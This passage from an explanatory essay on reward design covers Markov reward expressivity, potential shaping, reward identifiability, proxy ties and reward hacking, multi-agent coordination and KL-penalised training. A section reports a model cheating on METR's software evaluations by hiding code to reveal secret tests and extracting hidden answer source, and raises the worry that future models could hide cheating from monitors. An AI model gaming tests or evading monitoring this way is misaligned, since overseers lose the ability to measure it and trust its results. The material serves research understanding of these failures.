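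*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds memory more efficiently. Omega-regular objectives are rules about behaviour that never ends, such as "keep returning to the depot". The method combines the environment with a finite-state automaton that tracks progress on the rule, and defines the reward on the combination. The learner can build this combination as it learns, without a model of the environment.

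The paper also has an example where one objective takes strict priority over another and the best policy may need infinite memory. To see why, suppose the robot must keep returning to its depot forever and loses a paid trip each time. If it returns after 10 trips, then after another 100, then after another 1,000 and so on, its average loss falls towards zero. A robot with finite memory can't lengthen the interval indefinitely.

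### Rewards with several dimensions

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the XOR task without adding memory. Each action receives several rewards, and a policy is acceptable if its return in each dimension reaches a minimum. Applied to the robot, Miura's example gives every high-street trip a reward of 1 in the first dimension and −1 in the second, and every canal trip 0 in both. The minimum returns are 2 and −8. If the days repeat for ever and γ is 0.9 per trip, the returns are:

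| Daily plan | First dimension (minimum 2) | Second dimension (minimum −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal, canal | 0 | 0 | No |
| Canal, high street | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| High street, canal | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| High street, high street | 10 | −10 | No |

The second dimension is the first with its sign reversed, so the two minimums together require a single return to be between 2 and 8. The task becomes possible because the robot no longer has to maximise its return.

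Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same expected visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one dimension per unacceptable policy, since each dimension can exclude one of them.

The guarantee doesn't cover policies that choose at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before every trip to pick its route. Its returns are 5 and −5, which meet both minimums, but it repeats its route on half the days. Adding dimensions can't exclude this policy, because its expected visits are halfway between those of the two acceptable plans. The designer can exclude it by using memory.

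A designer may instead want to rank all policies by combining several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking is equivalent to one given by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from a few degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest score on any of the rewards, or by how well they maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking more important than the optimal set because training in complex environments rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does produce.

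### What the reward hypothesis requires

The reward hypothesis is that rewards can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* represents a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including uncertain ones, and proves that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the five axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Some mix of a better and a worse option must be exactly as good as any option ranked between them. Mixing the same third possibility into two options must not change the preference between them. Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same experience before two histories may weaken the preference between them by a discount factor, which can depend on that experience, but can't reverse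 the preference.

The XOR task violates the fifth axiom because the designer's preference about the afternoon route reverses depending on the morning route. After a morning on the canal path, the designer prefers the high street, and after a morning on the high street, the canal path.

Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms can still be expressed as a reward if the designer lets the reward depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the change that step makes to the history's value. If the preferences also satisfy the fifth axiom, the reward doesn't need to depend on the whole history.

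Limits on acceptable risk can violate the other axioms. Suppose an owner wants the highest expected earnings from any plan whose expected safety score is at least zero. Plan A earns 1 and has a safety score of 0, while plan B earns 3 and has a score of −1, so the owner chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or plan C, which earns nothing and has a score of 1. Tossing between B and C gives an expected score of 0 and average earnings of 1.5, while tossing between A and C earns an average of 0.5. The owner now prefers the option with B, although both options include the same chance of C.

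The axioms aren't a test of whether a goal is reasonable, and someone who cares about the safety limit may reject the fourth one. People also have practical reasons to use Markov rewards despite their limits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the range of goals a reward can express as only one of the questions to ask about it. Markov rewards became popular largely because they suit dynamic programming, which breaks a long problem into single steps, as the Bellman equation does.

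### Many rewards, one optimal set

When a suitable reward does exist, there are infinitely many others with the same optimal set. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A less obvious method is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, with zero for states that end the task, and then changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

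R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. Later terms cancel in the same way, so the total change is −Φ(s₀). Since this depends only on where the agent starts, potential shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

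For the grid, the designer could use the optimal values as potentials. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 then has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Every other greedy move also has a reward of 0, including the final one into the goal. Bumping into a wall in cell 1 has a reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729. The robot gets immediate feedback on each mistake, and the same 16 deterministic policies remain optimal. A designer who doesn't know the optimal values can use a rough guess, such as the negative distance to the goal, without changing the optimal set.

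Other methods deliberately keep only part of the optimal set. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) searches for a reward that is non-zero in only a limited number of important states but still informative enough to speed up learning. The method guarantees that the policies it selects as optimal under the new reward were already optimal under the old one.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an explicit formula for all the rewards that are compatible with an expert's policy. To produce one, we choose any value V(s) for each state and set

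r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

for the actions that the expert takes. For every other action, we use the same expression and subtract a penalty. If all the penalties are positive, the expert's actions are the only optimal ones, while a penalty of zero creates a tie.

In the grid, an expert who uses every greedy action at least some of the time uses 12 of the 32 cell-action pairs. We can choose a value for each of the eight cells other than the goal and a penalty for each of the 20 pairs the expert never uses. That gives 28 free numbers for a reward function with 32 entries, because the ties in cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 remove the other four. Observing this expert therefore tells us very little about the size of the rewards.

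### What behaviour and comparisons reveal

Developers often try to learn a reward from data instead of writing it down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an expert's behaviour, while reinforcement learning from human feedback usually infers it from people's comparisons between outputs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data.

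An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Many methods assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βq*), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In cell 1 of the grid, moving right has a q* value 0.0729 higher than moving up. If β is 10, the expert moves right about 2.07 times as often as up, and an observer who knows β can calculate the 0.0729 difference from this ratio. A perfect expert never moves up, so the observer learns only that moving up is worse.

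Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. Neither affects which policies are optimal in the environment that produced the data.

Comparisons can reveal even more if the errors follow a similar pattern. Suppose people compare two sequences of events and choose the better one more reliably when the difference in return is larger. Unlimited comparisons of this kind, including comparisons of single steps, determine the reward for every possible transition. If people compare only complete sequences from the starting states, the comparisons don't determine the rewards for transitions the agent can't reach, and they don't show whether the reward has been changed by potential shaping that gives all the starting states the same potential.

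Comparisons without errors may reveal less, because they provide only a ranking. Three trips with returns of 10, 6 and 0 would be ranked the same way if their returns were 10, 1 and 0. A coin toss between the best and worst trips is worth 5 on average, so it is worse than the middle trip in the first case but better in the second. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments error-free comparisons aren't enough to identify the optimal policies.

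These results describe the most any algorithm could learn, but real data are limited. The results also rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues think it unlikely that a human expert follows a Boltzmann-rational policy exactly, and they warn that a method may appear to reveal more only because its assumptions are less realistic.

### When the environment changes

Two rewards that agree everywhere in one environment can make different actions optimal in another. Suppose the canal path is crowded on half of weekday trips and nine in ten weekend trips, and the robot can't tell in advance whether it will be crowded. Reward A gives 10 for using the path, crowded or not. Reward B gives 16 when the path is clear and 4 when it is crowded. Both give 8 for using the high street.

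| | Canal path, weekday | Canal path, weekend | High street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward under A | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected reward under B | 10 | 5.2 | 8 |

On weekdays, the two rewards have the same expected value for each route, so even a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave identically under both. At weekends, A favours the canal path and B favours the high street. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this result. If the rules for moving between states change for every action, and the reward can depend on the next state, then knowing the expected reward of every action in the old environment does not restrict what the expected rewards could be in the new one.

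People's comparisons could distinguish these two rewards, because a clear trip and a crowded trip are equally good under A but not under B. But if the path were never crowded on weekdays, no kind of weekday data could reveal the reward for a crowded trip. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, or from sources that leave different parts of the reward unknown. Potential shaping is safe even when the environment changes, because it still preserves the optimal policies.

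A task can also be expressible with a reward in each of two environments but not with the same reward in both. Abel and colleagues give an example with two main states, X and Y. The designer wants the agent to take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the desired policy leads to X and stays there. In the other environment, the effects are reversed and the same policy leads to Y and stays there. A reward that depends only on the state has to favour X in the first environment and Y in the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both.

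If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the intended actions and −1 for the others solves this example in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist even for such rewards. Skalse and Abate prove this for tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can penalise the agent for entering any state from which it can't return. But a street that is one-way in one environment may be two-way in another, so no single Markov reward expresses this task in every environment.

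## Does it matter which of several optima a system picks?

When several policies tie for the highest reward, a designer might reasonably consider it a waste of time to choose between them. If the reward covers everything the designer cares about, nobody gains or loses by which policy the system ends up with.

"Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, analyses this kind of situation. In their sense, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, according to a passage that Sunstein quotes in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*. When their preferences are symmetrical, they pick. In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of being offered one candy from a bowl of apparently identical ones. You have no reason to take any particular candy, but you would rather have one than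 none, so you pick. A robot with two 12-minute routes is in the same position, and would only lose time by waiting for a reason to prefer one.

The 1977 paper defends picking in three kinds of case, which Ben-Menahem (2020) describes in *Changing one's mind*. A shopper takes one of several identical cans from a shelf and would have been no better or worse off with another. A contestant faces two doors that look the same, with treasure behind only one. A traveller could compare hotels but picks one to save the effort. All three people act rationally, but the contestant's pick greatly affects the result.

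A tie shows only that the objective doesn't distinguish between the options, which may be nearly identical or very different. Designers often leave details out of an objective to save effort, so tied options may differ in ways that matter. The case for ignoring ties therefore depends on the objective recording everything that matters, and on each option's value staying the same whatever anyone else picks.

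### A tie and a trade-off

Suppose the delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a hotel lobby and gets a reward of −1 for every second it takes. It can go past the reception desk, behind the sofas, or between two display stands, where it will knock over a vase. The owner wants a quick delivery but would accept a delay of 500 seconds to save the vase. The reward is a proxy objective, which the robot optimises in place of what the owner wants.

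| Route | Seconds | Proxy value | Vase | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the desk | 40 | −40 | Intact | −40 |
| Behind the sofas | 40 | −40 | Intact | −40 |
| Between the stands | 40 | −40 | Broken | −540 |

All three routes are optimal under the proxy, which gives the robot no incentive to break or protect the vase. If the robot picks a route at random, it has a one in three chance of breaking the vase on its first trip. If it picks afresh every time, the chance that the vase breaks within ten trips is 98 per cent. If it always repeats its first pick, it will either break the vase on the first trip or never break it.

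Now suppose the route between the stands takes only 38 seconds. Its proxy value rises to −38, which makes it the only optimum, and a robot that optimises perfectly will break the vase. This is a trade-off, because the proxy value improves but the owner loses something they value.

We can tell a tie from a trade-off by comparing the optimal value with the best proxy value that any acceptable option achieves. In the table both are −40, so the vase is at risk only from a tie. With the faster route they are −38 and −40, which makes it a trade-off. The penalty for breaking the vase has to exceed the difference between the two values. In the tie, any penalty, however small, removes the harmful route from the optimal set, but in the trade-off the penalty has to exceed 2 to outweigh the two seconds saved.

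As in the chess and maze examples, better optimisation makes the trade-off worse but doesn't affect the tie. A robot that accepts any route within two seconds of the best time might still avoid the vase when the route between the stands takes 38 seconds.

The proxy can also protect the vase by accident. If the route between the stands took 41 seconds, an optimal robot would avoid it, but only until a smoother carpet made the route fast enough to be optimal.

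### Omitted variables at extreme values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that when a system optimises over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad.

An optimiser need not push an omitted variable to an extreme if that variable has no effect on the ones in the objective. Extreme and moderate values then score equally well. The optimiser has a reason to go to extremes when changing the omitted variable improves something in the objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for arriving early will run its motor at full power, because this gets it there sooner and the objective doesn't count wear on the motor.

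Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result of this kind. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The robot's proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. A constraint limits which states the robot can reach. Every attribute counts towards this limit, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or without limit if it has no maximum.

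They first show that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and increase an attribute that the proxy rewards, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

An attribute may be tolerable even at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, the reachable states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds only if the condition does.

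They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. To put numbers on this, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

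| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value first rises with the proxy and then falls below its starting value. The proxy has only one optimum here, so no rule for breaking ties could improve the outcome.

The theorem covers trade-offs but not ties like the one in the lobby. It assumes that every attribute counts towards the limit, so preserving an omitted attribute always lowers the score a system can reach on the proxy. That assumption fails in the lobby, where all three routes take 40 seconds and saving the vase takes no extra time.

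### Proxies that merge distinctions

A proxy can include everything the owner cares about and still give equal scores to things that differ in value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Equal scores don't count as a reversal, so an unhackable proxy can give the same score to policies that the owner ranks differently.

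Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives 1 for each clean room. The owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at either 2 or 3:

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy value | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
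| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, any two rooms are worth more than any one room, and the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy like this a simplification, because it treats as equal some outcomes the owner ranks differently, without reversing any of the owner's rankings or adding new ones. If the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, but the proxy ranks them the other way, so the pair is hackable.

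A proxy that leaves out a room can also be safe in this sense. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, and the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that this pair is unhackable. The proxy has two optima, cleaning all three rooms and cleaning all but the kitchen, which are worth 3 and 2 to the owner. An unhackable proxy never ranks the worse of two options higher, but it can rank them equally, and a system that picks arbitrarily between these two may lose a third of the value.

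If the proxy also ignores the bedroom, it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, and the pair becomes hackable.

These examples assume that the robot's policy is deterministic. If the robot can also act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. In the example where the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy looked safe. But a robot that always cleans the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1, while one that cleans the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.8. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, although its true value is lower.

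The same construction works whenever the proxy scores two policies equally but the owner prefers one of them, unless the proxy gives every policy the same score. Suppose X and Y tie and the owner prefers Y. If some policy Z has a lower proxy score, we can alter Y so that the robot occasionally follows Z instead. The proxy then ranks the altered policy below X, but if Z is rare enough, the owner still prefers it to X. If no policy scores lower than X and Y, some policy must score higher, and mixing a little of it into X makes the proxy rank the altered X above Y, while the owner still prefers Y.

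This argument uses a robot that tosses a coin once and then sticks to one policy. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise separately in each state. They also show that the result holds if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the optimum.

So even the harmless-looking tie in the lobby makes the reward hackable. Suppose there is also a 60-second detour, and the robot takes it once in a hundred trips and otherwise goes past the desk. Its average time is 40.2 seconds, so the proxy ranks it below a robot that breaks the vase in 40. But this reversal gives the robot no reason to prefer the vase-breaking route to the other two optimal routes, which are harmless. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it ignores how likely training is to produce the policies it compares. They write that hackability is "far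 from a guarantee of hacking".

The definition is easier to satisfy for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. Unless the policies all lead to the same expected visits, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. But a designer can't always choose which policies the proxy ranks equally. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of them. For each of those 12, only one pair of policies can be made equal without making all four equal.

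### Programs that pass the tests

Programmers often judge software by running it on test cases, and developers use the share of tests passed as a reward for language models that write code. Suppose a model must write a program that decides whether a year from 2000 to 2999 is a leap year, and there are 20 tests. One possible program applies the calendar's rules. Another stores the answers to the 20 tests and returns "no" for every other year. Both pass every test and get the full reward. If ten of the tested years are leap years, the second program is wrong about the other 233 leap years in the range.

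The tests leave 980 years unchecked, so 2⁹⁸⁰ (about 10²⁹⁵) patterns of answers would pass every test, and only one of them is correct. More tests would reduce the number of patterns that pass, but most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all.

A tie can turn into a trade-off when the honest solution is difficult. Suppose a language model writes a program in good faith but forgets that most century years aren't leap years. If 2100 is among the 20 tests, this program passes 19 and the one with stored answers passes all 20. A correct program would tie with the stored answers, but the best honest program this model can write scores lower.

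Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. By June 2026, it was common enough in one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to disrupt an attempt to measure the model's abilities. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

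METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts:

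| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. When a model cheats on a task, passing the test doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates a model that could have solved some of the tasks, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not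 far ahead of its rivals.

METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. In its own account of the model, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

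METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A monitor gives the same clean result for an honest model as for one that successfully hides its cheating. If developers train a model to get clean results from the monitor, both behaviours score equally well.

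### When the result depends on someone else's pick

In the lobby and test examples, the designer could blame an incomplete objective. With more than one agent, a tie can matter even if the objective is complete. Suppose two companies' robots meet in a narrow alley. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and the owners don't mind which. A company that trains its robots together can settle on either rule and get a perfect score. But if the other company has settled on the opposite rule, the two companies' robots will collide.

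Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They share a reward of 1 if they pull the same lever and get nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that the players could agree on, so two strangers can do no better than pull at random, for an expected reward of 0.1.

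Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Most methods for training cooperative agents use self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. Such a pair does best by agreeing on any one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, so there are nine tied optima. Two agents from separate training runs are each equally likely to have settled on any of the nine, so they match with probability 1/9 and their expected reward is about 0.11. If both had pulled the inferior lever, they would have received 0.9.

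In the three-by-three grid, the robot could combine greedy actions from different optimal policies and still act optimally. This doesn't work for the levers. "Both pull lever 1" and "both pull lever 2" are optimal, but if each agent follows a different one of these plans, the reward is 0. Choosing at random between tied options also lowers the expected reward here, although it didn't for the single robot.

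Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, takes this into account. It trains an agent with a partner that follows the same policy, but after a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable in the game. For the levers, this means shuffling the nine that pay 1. Let p be the probability that the agent pulls the 0.9 lever. Its expected reward during training is then

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

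because two players who both avoid that lever match one time in nine. The expression is about 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, and it is lower than 0.9 everywhere in between. Other-play therefore selects the lever that successful self-play would never choose. Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use this method, neither can improve the expected result by changing to another.

They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and have to rely on hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

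| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their own partners are almost identical, so these scores did not indicate how differently the agents would do with strangers. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The sample is small, but other-play did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in only three.

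Other-play can also have more than one optimal solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which players see each other's first move. If their first moves match, they can both repeat that move or both switch to the other lever. Both rules are optimal under other-play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they will fail in the second round.

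Language models complicate this further because they can use the names of things to break ties. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If the players agree on what the light means, they earn 10. If each picks a meaning independently and at random, they average zero, so strangers do better to remove the wall and earn a guaranteed 5.

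In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, chose "light on" to mean a cat, although it had written in its reasoning that neither meaning was preferable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite meaning the natural convention and guessed wrongly. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, but it didn't interpret the light consistently enough to justify the change.

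Greater ability didn't reliably help. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Names sometimes helped the models coordinate. In a similar game with options called A and C and actions called 1 and 2, models that wrote their strategies as programs nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2. But alphabetical order is unreliable because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Labels can also cause failures when there is a single best joint plan. In another game, the models could coordinate on a lever that gave a reward of 1.01 or on one marked with a big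 red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, but Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the cat and dog game, the models consistently removed the wall. The same instruction hurt them in games where players could have worked out a convention during play, because they kept taking the safe option.

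## Which of the equally rewarded behaviours does reinforcement learning settle on?

When language models learn to solve mathematical and programming problems, almost every question has many equally rewarded answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer here means the whole text the model writes, including its reasoning, so even a sum with one right result has many correct answers. For a given question, the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible answers, and its expected reward is the total probability of the correct ones. This objective is linear, like the one on the triangle, and any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers has the maximum expected reward of 1, however it divides the probability among them.

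*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the example of a question with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right half the time. Any policy that gives only correct answers would have an expected reward of 1, whether it always gives the same one or mixes them. One such policy is the filtered model, which drops the wrong answers and scales up the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, giving 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. A developer could get the same distribution without any training by sampling from the original model until a correct answer appears.

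Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) overlook this tie in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, where they state that without a bonus for randomness, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer. Their proof relies on a theorem about linear objectives, which guarantees only that some optimum does so. The filtered model is a counterexample to their claim, because it is always correct and uses three answers. In their experiments, however, training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, did raise its average confidence in its answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The reward doesn't require this concentration, so something else in the training must cause it.

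### A penalty that leaves one optimum

Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward, which is a cost for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it was before training. If a(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the new policy's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(q‖a) = the sum over all answers of q(y) log(q(y)/a(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the five-answer example, the filtered model has a divergence of log(1/0.5), or 0.69, and a policy that always gives the first answer has one of log(1/0.10), or 2.30. The objective becomes

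J(q) = expected reward − β × KL(q‖a)

where the developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

For any β above zero, this objective has exactly one optimum. To find it, multiply each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

p(y) = a(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

If we take logarithms and rearrange, the reward of each answer is r(y) = β log Z + β log(p(y)/a(y)). Substituting this into the objective gives

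J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q‖p)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Every other policy therefore scores lower than p. For the five answers, the optimum at different values of β is:

| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answers 4 and 5, each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 73% |
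| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 99.3% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |

The second answer is 2.2 times as likely as the first in every row, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered model. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so all the mixtures of correct answers tie again. The filtered model is one of them, as Berge's theorem implies.

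When β is small, the filtered model scores only slightly higher than other policies that are always correct. Its advantage over "always give the first answer" is 1.61β, or 0.0016 when β is 0.001. A training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could end at either policy.

The effect of β also depends on how good the reference model already is. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90 per cent accuracy takes a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, and a little over 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests that developers choose the accuracy they want and calculate β from it. Starting accuracy varies between questions, but a single training run usually applies one β to easy and hard questions alike. With β at 0.2, accuracy should rise from 50 to 99.3 per cent on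 one question, but only from 0.1 to 13 per cent on another.

The developer's choice of reference model and β makes the optimum unique, but the optimum inherits the reference model's faults. Suppose the five answers are programs, and the second passes the tests only because it has stored the expected results. The reference model writes this program 22 per cent of the time and the filtered model 44 per cent, because the penalty does not distinguish it from the two programs that compute their results. A correct approach that the reference model uses once in a million attempts would still be rare, appearing about twice in a million.

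### When the model can't match the optimum

The proof above assumes the policy can be any distribution over answers, but a real network can produce only some distributions. If it can't produce the ideal one, a much narrower policy may score better on the penalised objective than one that resembles the filtered model.

Dymetman compares two such policies for the five answers. One is close to the filtered model but is still wrong 7 per cent of the time. The other is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but gives the third answer in 88 per cent of cases. Their divergences from the reference model are about 0.44 and 1.22. The narrow policy's accuracy is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β larger, so it scores higher overall when β is below about 0.064. A developer who lowers β to get more accuracy could therefore lose most of the variety in the answers. Researchers call this loss mode collapse,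 where a mode is a distinct kind of answer the policy could give.

A narrow policy is also easier for a language model to learn. The model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so to repeat a single correct answer it only has to learn which token comes next at each point. Matching the filtered model requires getting the probabilities right at every point where correct answers branch, which Dymetman notes is provably impossible for some models and checkers.

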